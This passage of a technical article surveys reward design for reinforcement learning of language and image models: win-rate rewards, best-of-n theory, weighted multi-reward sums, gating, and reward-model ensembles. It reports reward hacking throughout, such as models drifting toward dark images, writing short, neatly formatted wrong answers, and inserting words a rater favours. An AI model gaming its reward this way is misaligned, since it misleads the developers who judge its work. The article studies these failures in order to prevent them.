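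Wang and colleagues blame GRPO's habit of enlarging tiny score differences. Their remedy replaces each image's score with its win rate, the share of the other images in its group that it beats:

$$w_i = \frac{\text{number of images that image } i \text{ beats}}{G - 1}$$

Here $G$ is the group size. In their full method, a different model, trained to compare pairs of images, decides each contest. This changes the rater as well as the form of the reward, so they also ran a version that kept UnifiedReward and turned its scores into win rates. The table shows results on two benchmarks of how well images match their prompts.

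| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from the pairwise model | 69.46 | 70.53 |

The full method beat training on scores by 5.84 points on UniGenBench, but turning the same rater's scores into win rates gained only 0.70. On GenEval, the full method gained 3.25 points, of which the conversion accounted for 0.85. Most of the improvement therefore came with the new rater.

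The conversion had a more striking effect on gaming. Wang and colleagues report that it substantially reduced the drift toward dark images. The rater was the same, so the form of the reward must have caused the reduction. However, they support this with sample images rather than a measurement of darkness. The model trained on UnifiedReward's scores did better than the starting model on three quality scores not used in training, so those scores did not reveal the problem.

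Why win rates helped is less clear. Wang and colleagues argue that win rates spread the images out between 0 and 1, so dividing by the standard deviation no longer enlarges tiny gaps. But their method still divides the win rates by their standard deviation, so the values of $A_i$ in any group with differences still have a standard deviation of 1. Without ties, eight images always have win rates of 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, so the best image gets an $A_i$ of 1.53 whether it is far better than the rest or only slightly better.

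The conversion does limit the reward for an extreme score. Suppose one image exploits the rater and scores 3.60, while seven others that don't exploit it score from 3.00 to 3.06. The next table compares the first image with the best of the other seven.

| Image | Score | $A_i$ from scores | $A_i$ from win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 3.60 | 2.63 | 1.53 |
| Best honest image | 3.06 | −0.22 | 1.09 |

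With scores, the exploit raises the average so far that training discourages even the best honest image. With win rates, the exploit still ranks first, but training also makes good honest images more likely. Win rates don't protect against a small, consistent bias, however. If four of the eight images are slightly darker and the rater gives each of them an extra 0.01 points, the dark images get an $A_i$ of 1 and the others −1 under either reward.

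The two methods also differ in what they compare an answer with. Preference As Reward uses the starting model, which never improves, so the reward levels off as the policy surpasses it. Pref-GRPO compares each image with others from the current policy, so the average win rate stays at one half and the incentive to win more comparisons persists. KataGo's moving centre kept up the incentive to win by more in the same way. Wang and colleagues saw no drift toward degraded images over their training runs, but if a rater always preferred the darker of two images, the reward would keep favouring darker images.

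Comparisons also take longer to run. With groups of eight, judging pairs took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3, and with groups of 16 it took 22 seconds instead of 5. Developers can avoid this by converting existing scores into win rates, because each image still needs only one score.

### Best-of-n, judged by win rate

With one rater, best-of-n selection picks the same answer whether we use scores or win rates. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) instead use the win rate to judge the selected answer, measuring how often it is truly better than a fresh answer from the starting model, with a tie counting as half a win.

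Their work is mathematical, with no experiments. They assume that answers have true rewards, that the $n$ draws are independent, and that the rater is usually right about which of two typical answers is better. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of such pairs that it gets wrong. Compared with any other policy $\pi^*$, the win rate of best-of-n falls short by at most a constant times

$$n\,\varepsilon \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \mathcal{E}_M(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}), \qquad M = \frac{n}{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$$

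The second term measures the probability that $\pi^*$ gives answers in excess of $M$ times what the starting model gives them. It shrinks as $n$ grows, because more draws turn up rarer good answers. The first term is the loss from reward hacking, and it grows with $n$. Best-of-n can make an answer up to $n$ times as likely as it was under the starting model, so rare answers that the rater overrates can become common. If one answer in a thousand is an exploit that the rater always ranks first, best-of-10 returns an exploit about 1 percent of the time, best-of-100 about 9.5 percent, and best-of-1,000 about 63 percent.

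Sriraman and Block's variant removes this growth. The developer draws $n$ answers, keeps the highest-scoring fraction $1/M$, and returns one of those at random. With $M = 10$, the exploit in the example makes up about 1 percent of the top tenth, however many answers the developer draws. The shortfall is then at most a constant times

$$\mathcal{E}_M(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}) + M\varepsilon + \frac{1}{n}$$

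where $M$ is now the developer's choice. No term grows with $n$, and this is the sense in which the variant provably eliminates reward hacking. The rater's errors still count, through $M\varepsilon$, and the developer has to choose $M$ without knowing $\varepsilon$ exactly. The variant also gives up some quality when the rater is right. With a perfect rater, a random answer from the top tenth beats a fresh answer 95 percent of the time, while best-of-100 does so 99 percent of the time.

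They also prove that no method that only draws and scores answers can do much better by this measure, in the worst case, than best-of-$n$ with a well-chosen $n$. Earlier theory found that best-of-$n$ fell short, but it measured the average true reward. The win rate is an easier standard because it is bounded, so a disastrous answer counts as one loss, the same as a slightly disappointing one. Sriraman and Block show that a small $\varepsilon$ guarantees nothing about the average true reward, so their win-rate result gives little assurance to a developer whose model might occasionally give dangerous medical advice.

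The guarantee also needs an accurate rater. Fu and colleagues' reward model agreed with about 70 percent of the preferences in its test data. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.3, the first term would exceed 1, the largest possible shortfall, with three draws. The true $\varepsilon$ may be lower, since some of the disagreement comes from noise in the preferences. Best-of-n may also do much better than its worst case.

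### A biased rater gives biased win rates

Suppose a rater adds 0.1 points to the longer of two equally good answers. The logistic formula gives the longer answer a 52.5 percent chance of winning, so the bias has little effect. If the higher score simply wins, the longer answer wins every time. Turning scores into wins and losses can therefore increase the effect of a small bias, although it reduces the effect of a large one.

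Wang and colleagues tested their method with a faulty rater by reversing 10 percent of its pairwise verdicts at random. The UniGenBench score fell only from 69.46 to 67.92. We should expect roughly this small a drop, because random reversals move every win rate toward one half on average without changing the order, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation then widens the differences again. But a rater that reversed its verdict whenever one image was darker would change the order, and more comparisons by the same rater wouldn't correct the error.

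## What goes wrong when both kinds of signal are added together?

KataGo's reward added a small term for the score to a larger one for winning, and the two seldom conflicted because both came from the same game. But developers of language models often add up marks that measure quite different things. A mathematics model might earn one outcome-only mark for a correct final answer and graded marks for style, length or clarity. Even if every mark is accurate, worse work can get a higher total.

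The usual formula is a weighted sum,

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_K r_K$$

where $r_k$ is the $k$th mark and $w_k$ its weight. Developers choose the weights to express their priorities, but a mark's influence on training also depends on how much it varies.

### Weight times spread

GRPO compares each attempt only with other attempts at the same problem, so a mark that every attempt earns has no effect, whatever its weight. In attempt $i$'s $A_i$, the part that comes from mark $k$ is

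$$\frac{w_k\,(r_{k,i} - \bar r_k)}{s}$$

where $\bar r_k$ is the group's average for that mark and $s$ is the standard deviation of the total. If the mark itself has a standard deviation of $s_k$ within the group, this part has a typical size of $w_k s_k / s$. A mark's influence is therefore its weight times its spread.

Suppose a model solves 5 percent of its problems. A pass/fail mark for correctness then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95}$, or about 0.22. If a graded mark for style has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the same weight, style has about 1.4 times as much influence as correctness.

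Groups vary widely around that average. The table assumes groups of eight attempts, with a style spread of 0.3 in every group and no relation between style and correctness.

| Correct attempts | Share of groups | Spread of the pass/fail mark | Its share of the total's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 28% | 0.33 | 55% |
| 2 | 5% | 0.43 | 68% |

In two groups out of three, every attempt fails, so the model learns only from the style mark. Lowering the weight on style doesn't help in these groups. If we cut it from 1 to 0.01, the differences between attempts shrink a hundredfold, but so does $s$, and $A_i$ stays the same.

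Dividing by the spread across a whole batch of problems, instead of the group's own spread, avoids this. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that a group with tiny differences then has a tiny effect.

The total's spread, $s$, also depends on whether the marks vary together. The variance of a total is the sum of the variances of its parts plus their covariances (*CorrGRPO*, 2026). If long answers are more often correct but lose marks for length, the two marks partly cancel and $s$ shrinks. Every other mark then gains influence, even one that is mostly noise.

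A second reward can still be useful when all the attempts fail. In *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025), for example, an added reward for diversity restores some differences in score for the model to learn from. But the model may learn to earn the second reward at the expense of the first.

### A higher total with fewer correct answers

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO on 10,000 mathematics problems. They gave equally weighted rewards for a correct answer, the required format and an acceptable length. Between training steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while average accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The total rose because the combined reward for format and length increased from 1.19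 to 1.88 out of 2.

The model had begun to write short, neatly formatted, wrong answers. The length mark gave full credit to any answer up to 2,800 tokens (words or pieces of words) and fell to zero at 3,000, the maximum length. A one-line guess in the right format therefore earned two marks out of three.

Adding marks together can lead to reward hacking even when none of the marks is faulty. Yuan and colleagues call this *aggregation-induced reward hacking*. For example, a correct answer in the wrong format and a wrong answer in the right format both total 2 if their lengths are acceptable. Training uses only the total, so it treats the two answers as equally good. Yuan and colleagues call this *profile aliasing*, where a profile is the list of an answer's separate marks.

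Once nearly every attempt earns the format and length marks, those marks hardly vary. By the weight-times-spread rule, accuracy should then become the main influence on training, and the model might recover. One obstacle is that correct answers have become rare. At a 9 percent success rate, about 47 percent of groups of eight attempts contain no correct answer, if all the problems are equally hard.

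The other obstacle is that long reasoning can lose the easy marks. Suppose it solves a problem 40 percent of the time but hits the length limit in half of all attempts, losing all three marks. It averages $0.4 + 2 \times 0.5 = 1.4$. A quick guess that is right 5 percent of the time but always finishes averages 2.05. For long reasoning to earn more, accuracy would need nearly three times the weight of each other mark. Yuan and colleagues call this kind of trap *shortcut lock-in*.

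### Weights that change during training

Their remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection, recalculates the weights as training goes on. For each mark, it keeps running estimates of the average $\mu_k$, the spread $\sigma_k$ and the latest change in the average, $\Delta_k$. It turns these into three signals:

$$S_k = \log\left(1 + e^{5(\bar\mu - \mu_k)}\right), \quad V_k = 1 + \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}, \quad P_k = \log\left(1 + e^{-5\Delta_k}\right)$$

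Here $\bar\mu$ is the average over all the marks, and the constants come from the main mathematics experiment. $S_k$ is high for a mark that lags behind the others, $V_k$ for one that varies a lot relative to its average, and $P_k$ for one that has stalled or is getting worse. The new weight is the product of the three, scaled so that the weights average 1.

We can roughly estimate the effect from the averages at step 40 if we assume that format and length have equal averages and spreads and that no mark is changing. Accuracy then gets a weight of about 2.87, and format and length get about 0.065 each. The short wrong answer that earned 2 points now earns 0.13, while a correct answer with neither of the other marks earns 2.87.

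The next table gives average scores, out of 100, on three sets of competition-style problems. DRBO is an earlier adaptive method, and the version shown favours marks that are already improving.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Accuracy weighted twice as much as each other mark | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
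| DRBO | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 |
| Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

With equal weights, training made the model much worse at mathematics. Doubling the relative weight on accuracy recovered less than half of the loss. Only the adaptive weights improved on the starting model, but with them the model scored about 24 points lower on format and 25 lower on length than with equal weights. Yuan and colleagues attribute these lower scores to harder problems, which need longer reasoning that sometimes runs out of room before the model can close its answer properly.

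Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the designer values each mark. If all three mattered equally, equal weights would be better, with a mean of 75.4 against 66.8 for adaptive weights. But most people care more about a correct answer than a well-formatted one, so accuracy probably matters more here. On a second model, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, adaptive weights raised accuracy to 18.6, from 15.9 under equal weights, while format and length each fell by less than a point.

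The 23-point gap in accuracy between equal and adaptive weights is large, but smaller differences may be noise because most figures come from single training runs and the hardest test set has only 30 distinct problems. The headline result also comes from the most accurate settings tried. The least accurate settings still beat equal weights by 17 points but scored slightly below the starting model.

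The same method helped models that answer questions from supplied documents and cite them. Citing a relevant document is easier than extracting the answer from it. In one failure, the documents named the right person, Rob Davies, but the model cited the relevant document and described a government department without naming him. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adaptive weights raised average correctness from 37.4 to 65.7 and the citation score from 81.0 to 85.4.

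### A search agent with five marks

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a slower failure. The book, subtitled *What Broke & Why*, is a record of training runs on one or a few graphics processors. One project trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Its reward was a weighted sum of five parts:

- F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1
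- a reward for grounding, meaning that the retrieved text supports the answer
- a penalty for the number of searches
- a penalty for repeating similar searches
- a penalty for malformed search commands

At step 500, the model gave exactly the right answer to 26.8 percent of held-out questions. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50 and grounding to about 88 percent, but exact answers had fallen to 19.9 percent. The run collapsed around step 1,302, with responses growing until they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but the model collapsed again at step 1,416.

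The log for step 1,000 shows about one search per question. This fits better with a model avoiding the two search penalties than with the book's description of a model that had learned to search a lot and look diligent. In either case, the model could earn the behavioural marks without finding the right answer. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because many of the project's early tests used only about 36 questions per dataset.

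Removing the extra marks didn't work either. A model trained on F1 alone ran many useless searches and also collapsed, and Verma stopped that run at around step 600. The explanation offered is that several different marks rarely stop varying at the same time, so the model still has some differences to learn from, which is the benefit of a second mark described above.

### Paying for style only when the answer is right

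Verma's fix was to multiply the four behavioural parts by a gate that opens as the answer improves:

$$R = F_1 + \frac{F_1}{1 + e^{-F_1}} \times (\text{grounding reward} - \text{penalties})$$

The gate is 0 at an F1 of 0, 0.31 at 0.5 and 0.73 at 1, so good behaviour adds to the reward only when the answer is at least partly right. Suppose an answer earns 0.4 for behaviour. If it is wrong, it receives 0.4 under the plain sum (with full weight on F1) and nothing with the gate. If it is right, it receives 1.4 under the plain sum and 1.29 with the gate.

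As Verma notes, a smooth gate, unlike an on/off switch, gives a nearly right answer some credit for good behaviour, so two imperfect attempts can earn different rewards. Verma also favours the smooth gate because it keeps the reward differentiable, but that doesn't matter here, because this kind of training uses only the value of the reward and never differentiates it.

The gate doesn't fully explain why the later runs went better. When Verma removed it from the finished recipe, the model did worse but didn't collapse. That recipe also included Clip-Cov, a method that keeps the model from settling too quickly on a narrow range of responses. The plain sum therefore seems to have encouraged the gaming, but the collapse had other causes as well.

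Gating works only if the model sometimes succeeds. In the earlier example with a 5 percent success rate, the model learns nothing from two-thirds of groups when the gate is fully closed, whereas before it learned style from them. Verma recommends training on examples first, giving partial credit or starting with easier problems. F1 helped in the search project because it gives partial credit.

A gate also removes penalties from wrong answers, so a model that cannot answer correctly could run a hundred searches without losing marks. For long tasks such as filling in web forms, Verma therefore keeps some marks outside the gate, including penalties for unsafe actions, invalid commands and endless repetition. Verma puts marks for efficiency inside the gate, because otherwise a model can earn them by stopping early.

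A gate makes all the other marks depend on the correctness check, so getting a wrong answer past the check earns more. In the three-mark mathematics example, doing this with a short, well-formatted answer raises the reward from 2 to 3 under the plain sum, but from 0 to 3 with an on/off gate. GRPO's division would cancel much of this difference. A gate is therefore a good choice when the main mark is hard to fake and the secondary marks are easy to earn.

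### Putting every mark on the same scale

Another remedy divides out the marks' spreads, so that only the chosen weights determine how much each mark counts. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calculates a separate $A_i$ for each mark within the group, adds these using the weights, and then rescales the result across the whole batch.

In one example, each group has two attempts, and each attempt gets two pass/fail marks. The attempts total 0 and 1 in the first group, and 0 and 2 in the second. GRPO gives the attempts −1 and 1 in both groups, although the better attempt passed both checks in the second group and only one in the first. Before the final rescaling, GDPO gives −1 and 1 in the first group and −2 and 2 in the second.

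GDPO doesn't always separate attempts with equal totals. Liu and colleagues also describe three attempts, of which the first two pass only one check and the third passes only the other. They say GDPO would give these attempts non-zero values. It does so for each check separately, but the two sets of values are exact opposites, so they cancel when added with equal weights.

In the paper's experiments, models trained with GDPO learned to call software tools correctly and in the right format more reliably over five runs than models trained with GRPO. On one set of competition problems, GDPO improved accuracy by up to 6.3 percentage points for one model and 2.3 for another. In the tool-calling task, GRPO without its division step matched GDPO's gains in correctness, but the models failed to learn the format.

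Yuan and colleagues tested this independently on a mathematics task. With equal weights, GDPO reached 52.5 percent accuracy, compared with 37.5 percent for GRPO, while format and length scores each fell by about 8 points. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from how GRPO scales the marks. But GDPO still left the model slightly less accurate than before training, and adding adaptive weights raised accuracy to 57.2 percent.

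Putting the marks on equal scales doesn't help when every attempt at a problem is wrong, because correctness then contributes nothing and the other marks decide the update. Like GRPO, GDPO also enlarges trivial differences, so noise in one mark can affect the update as much as a real difference in another.

Verma tried normalising each mark separately in the search project, but none of the four versions worked. Verma's explanation is that equal scaling weakened correctness, and that F1, grounding and cost were too closely related to treat separately. But one version crashed, another ran out of memory at step 213 and a third stopped at around step 250, so the four attempts are weak evidence against normalising separately. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses GDPO to train another search agent.

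Liu and colleagues found scaling and weights insufficient when one mark was much easier than another. The model often optimized for the easy mark whatever the weights were. They got better results with an on/off gate, rewarding the easier mark only when the harder one reached a threshold. The weights then had more of the intended effect.

### Separate scales inside one learned rater

Scaling signals separately requires a separate score for each, but an ordinary reward model gives only one number. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, use a rater that learns three dimensions of preference from human comparisons. They describe these as roughly helpfulness against verbosity, accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness. Their method measures how far each answer beats the rest of its group on each dimension, scales the three results separately,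 and adds them with weights that depend on the prompt.

Umer and colleagues prove that an answer exploiting one dimension loses to a balanced answer if its weighted losses on the others exceed its weighted gain. This would hold for any weighted sum. Scaling each dimension separately helps by limiting the gain; in a group of eight, no answer can score above 2.65 on one dimension. But an exploit that scores 2.65 on one of three equally weighted dimensions and −1 on each of the others still totals 0.65, so training makes it more likely.

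They therefore add a monitor that records each dimension's share of the variation between answers at the start of training and tracks how it changes. If one dimension's share grows too much, the monitor lowers that dimension's weight and strengthens the KL penalty. This could fail once every answer uses the same exploit, because the exploited dimension would then vary less than before and the formula might raise its weight.

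Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with the method won 56.5 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 after correction for length, compared with 41.9 percent when trained with GRPO and an ordinary reward model. The method's three-dimensional reward model was the same size as the ordinary one and learned from the same preference data. It probably doesn't explain the gain by itself, because two older training methods that reduced its output to a single number did slightly worse with it than with the ordinary reward model.

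### Adding penalties as exploits appear

All these remedies need a designer, or a rater, to have separated the marks beforehand. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, start with one reward model and add pass/fail penalties during training:

$$R(y) = r(y) - 0.5 \times (\text{number of active penalties that apply to } y)$$

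Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and looks for undesirable patterns that the reward model seems to favour. It can propose one new penalty each time. A second, smaller model checks every response against the current list of penalties, and each penalty stays on the list until no response triggers it.

The tests covered mental-health counselling and short stories, and used a 35-billion-parameter model. When the reward model alone supplied the reward, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 percent. Almost every story came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Starting one reply with "Okay" is harmless, so nobody would have thought to forbid it in advance.

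| Task and benchmark | Training | Best score | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, MindEval | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counselling, MindEval | With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Stories, EQ-Bench | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Stories, EQ-Bench | With evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Late in training, the penalised models were still better than the ordinary ones had been at their best, so stopping the ordinary runs at the right moment would not have matched them. Stopping at the right moment would have recovered most of the benefit of Fu and colleagues' capped reward. In the counselling test, the model that judged the results had also written the penalties, which might have favoured the penalised run. But a different judge, Kimi-K3, also scored the penalised run higher late in training, at 4.05 against 3.59.

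The weight-times-spread rule explains why the timing of a penalty matters. A penalty of 0.5 has the largest spread, 0.25, when half of the responses in a group trigger it. If all of them trigger it, they all lose 0.5 and the penalty has no effect. It therefore has to be introduced while some responses still lack the pattern. Baldo and colleagues leave out GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, so the penalty isn't rescaled from group to group. As a result, a pattern that raises the reward model's score by more than 0.5 still increases the total reward.

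They also tried to repair the reward model by adding about 15,000 comparisons designed to teach it to reject the patterns they had found, then trained a fresh policy on it. The benchmark score again rose and then fell, and most of the exploits were new. Penalties written during training can target new exploits, but only after they appear, and checking every response adds work.

### When a plain weighted sum is enough

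Adding scores works well when they tend to improve together. Yuan and colleagues also trained models on scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which were highly correlated. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, equal weights raised the average score from 57.9 to 78.9, and adaptive weights raised it only slightly more, to 79.5. No score improved at the expense of the others. The same reward model supplied the training and test scores, so we can't tell whether the answers really improved that much.

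A plain sum is also fairly safe when the secondary mark is easy to earn without hurting the main goal. If the model soon learns to put its answer in a box on every attempt, the format mark stops varying and loses its influence. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, however, a model could earn the length mark by cutting short the reasoning it needed for a correct answer.

Secondary marks can be more useful if they are too small to outweigh the main one, as in KataGo, where no score could make a loss worth more than a win. For a language model, the main mark has to outweigh the others in average reward as well as on single answers. In the earlier example of long reasoning against quick guessing, giving accuracy a weight of 2.5 would make any correct answer worth more than any wrong one, but guessing would still earn more on average.

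Developers can estimate each mark's influence by sampling several answers per problem from the starting model, then multiplying the mark's weight by its spread among answers to the same problem. They should also plot the marks separately during training, because the spreads change as the model learns. Judging by the total in Yuan and colleagues' run, training seemed to be progressing rapidly between steps 35 and 40, but the accuracy mark fell by almost two-thirds.

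## Which way of combining raters leaves least to gain from fooling one?

A weighted sum lets a very high score from one rater make up for low scores from the others. That can be reasonable when the raters measure different things and the designer is willing to trade one off against another. When the raters all judge the same quality, a single very high score may be a mistake, and the designer can choose an aggregation rule that limits its effect.

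Suppose three raters score answers against a passing bar, so a positive score is a pass and its size is the margin. An honest answer scores (1, 1, 1). A worse answer contains something that fools the first rater, such as confident jargon, and scores (6, −0.5, −0.5).

| Rule | Honest answer | Answer that fools one rater | Which scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1 | (6 − 0.5 − 0.5)/3 = 1.67 | Fooling answer |
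| Median | Middle of 1, 1, 1 = 1 | Middle of −0.5, −0.5, 6 = −0.5 | Honest answer |
| Minimum | Lowest of 1, 1, 1 = 1 | Lowest of −0.5, −0.5, 6 = −0.5 | Honest answer |
| Majority vote | 3 passes out of 3: pass | 1 pass out of 3: fail | Honest answer |
| Sum of logistic scores | 0.731 + 0.731 + 0.731 = 2.19 | 0.998 + 0.378 + 0.378 = 1.75 | Honest answer |

The last row puts each score through the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-m})$, before adding.

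Under the mean, the fooling answer wins once the first rater gives it more than 4, and each further point adds a third of a point of reward, without limit. Under the other four rules, it cannot win, whatever score the first rater gives it. Even a perfect logistic score of 1 would bring its total only to 1.76.

Fooling one rater can still raise the combined score under the minimum or median if that rater's score determines the result. With scores of (2, 2, 0), inflating the third score by two points raises the minimum from 0 to 2, but raises the mean by only 0.67. With scores of (2, 0, −1), inflating the second score to 2 raises the median from 0 to 2. In both cases the gain stops when the inflated score reaches the next rater's score. Until then, each point of inflation raises the combined score three times as much as it would under the mean.

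### When the exploit fools more than one rater

The next table shows what happens when the exploit fools two raters, for scores of (6, 6, −0.5), or all three.

| Rule | Honest answer | Two raters fooled | Three raters fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 3.83 | 6 |
| Median | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Minimum | 1 | −0.5 | 6 |
| Majority vote | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Sum of logistic scores | 2.19 | 2.37 | 2.99 |

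When two raters are fooled, the median does worse than the mean because the middle score is now inflated and counts in full. Only the minimum still ranks the honest answer higher.

If all three raters are fooled, the exploit wins under every rule except the vote, where it ties. A tie does not push training toward the honest answer, so the exploit can persist, especially if it is easier to produce. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reports an example of such an exploit, in which training against any one of five reward models, or against all five together, made summaries much too long.

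### When only some raters report margins

A panel can also mix the two kinds of signal, as college football's did in 2001. Suppose each rater either reports its margin or votes 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the developer adds up the results. The exploit again fools only the first rater.

| Panel | Honest answer | Answer that fools the first rater |
|---|---|---|
| All three report margins | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 6 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 5 |
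| First reports its margin, others vote | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 6 + 0 + 0 = 6 |
| First reports its margin up to a cap of 2, others vote | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 |
| First votes, others report margins | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |
| All three vote | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 |

Which raters keep their margins can matter more than how many do. Here, going from three margin-sensitive raters to one makes the problem worse because the two that lose their margins are the ones that weren't fooled. They now vote 0 instead of subtracting from the total, so the exploit's lead grows from 2 points to 3. With two margin-sensitive raters, the honest answer wins by 3.

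The developer has to know which rater the exploit will fool. If it fools the second rater instead, the scores are (−0.5, 6, −0.5), and the panel in which only the first rater votes gives the exploit 0 + 6 − 0.5 = 5.5 and the honest answer 3. Capping all three margins at 2 is safer when the weak rater is unknown, because the exploit then totals 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1 whichever single rater it fools.

This is only arithmetic, and no experiment appears to have trained the same model on panels that differ only in which raters report margins. Verma gives the closest practical advice, recommending a continuous reward for an easily gamed proxy only if the developer gates or audits it. Verma also recommends testing a reward on hand-made good, bad and near-miss answers before training. For a mixed panel, the bad answers could include one designed to fool each rater in turn.

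### What each rule gives up

A rule that ignores extreme scores discards them even when they are correct. If the rule relies on the lowest score instead, one rater's mistakenly low score can determine the result.

Suppose the third rater wrongly gives long answers low scores. A long, careful answer gets (1, 1, −2), and an evasive one-line reply gets (−0.5, −0.5, 0). The minimum is −2 for the careful answer and −0.5 for the evasive one, so training on the minimum favours evasion. The mean (0 against −0.33) and the median (1 against −0.5) both rank the careful answer higher. Under the minimum, one bad rater can control the whole reward if it usually gives the lowest score.

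The median can fail when only a minority of raters notices something important. Suppose two raters check whether medical advice is clear, and only the third notices that the dose is dangerous. The dangerous answer scores (1, 1, −5), and a safe but slightly duller answer scores (0.8, 0.8, 0.8). The median ranks the dangerous answer higher, by 1 to 0.8, and a majority vote passes both answers. The mean gives the dangerous answer −1 and the minimum gives it −5, so both methods rank the safe answer higher.

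A vote discards how high each rater scored an answer. Scores of (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (3, 3, 3) both earn three passes, so a model gets no extra reward for improving on the first. An answer close to the bar may also pass or fail by chance. *OSReward* (2026), which tests models that judge whether an agent has completed a task on a computer, found that running the same judge twice on the same input changed 6 to 9 percent of its verdicts. Adding judges didn't help. In 99 percent of cases, at least one judge in the pool was right, but a vote couldn't identify which one. *OSReward* suggests weighting judges by their confidence instead, which requires some of the information a vote discards.

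The median and the minimum also need raters with a common zero point. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't supply one, because it uses only the differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding 3 to both of the third rater's scores in the first example doesn't change its preference, but the honest answer then gets (1, 1, 4) and the fooling answer (6, −0.5, 2.5). The medians are now 1 and 2.5, so the fooling answer wins. Under the mean, both answers gain one point and their order stays the same. To address this, Eisenstein and colleagues trained each reward model to keep the sum of the two scores in every comparison close to zero. Another way is to subtract the score of a reference answer, as in the three-rater example, where the passing bar serves as the zero point.

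### Penalising disagreement

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested the mean against two more cautious rules. One, *worst-case optimisation*, is the minimum. The other, *uncertainty-weighted optimisation*, takes the mean and subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

$$R = \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i - \bar r)^2$$

Here $k$ is the number of raters, $\bar r$ is their mean score, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. In the three-rater example, the raters agree on the honest answer, so its reward stays at its mean of 1. The fooling answer has a mean of 1.67 and a variance of $(4.33^2 + 2.17^2 + 2.17^2)/3 = 9.39$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, its reward is $1.67 - 4.69 = -3.03$. Any $\lambda$ above about 0.07 puts its reward below the honest answer's.

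Under this rule, fooling one rater too well lowers the reward. If the other two scores stay at −0.5 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the reward is highest when the first rater gives 1, and any higher score from that rater reduces it. However, the rule also penalises an excellent answer that only one rater recognises, and it does not penalise an exploit that fools all the raters equally. The right $\lambda$ also depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

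Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' overoptimization experiment with panels of five small reward models, each with 44 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter model as the gold rater. In one version, they reversed a quarter of the training votes to imitate disagreement between people. They used best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers per prompt. With the reversed votes, panels improved the final gold score by up to about 75 percent over the average single rater, but taking the mean still led to overoptimization, while the two cautious rules did not.

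Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The cautious rules reduced it, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). With a single rater, the coefficient had to be 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. The raters' disagreement helps explain the difference between the rules. With the reversed votes, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5 times during training on the mean, but only about 20 percent with the variance penalty. This suggests that the mean let the policy exploit individual raters that scored its answers too highly.

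Eisenstein and colleagues found less difference between the rules. They also used panels of five, but with larger reward models (220 million to 3 billion parameters) and human preference votes, and compared the mean, the median, the minimum and the mean minus one standard deviation. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was worse overall. But when the smaller reward models were used for summarising Reddit posts, the minimum and the mean minus one standard deviation did slightly better than the mean.

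A likely explanation is that cautious rules help most when raters make large mistakes on different answers. Coste and colleagues' raters were small and learned from votes that were often wrong, so one might badly overrate an answer that the others scored correctly. When raters are more accurate, or make the same mistakes, an answer like (6, −0.5, −0.5) should be rarer, and the choice of rule should matter less. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so they can't confirm this explanation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) still favours the minimum, arguing that it handles raters' uncertainty better and is simple to use.

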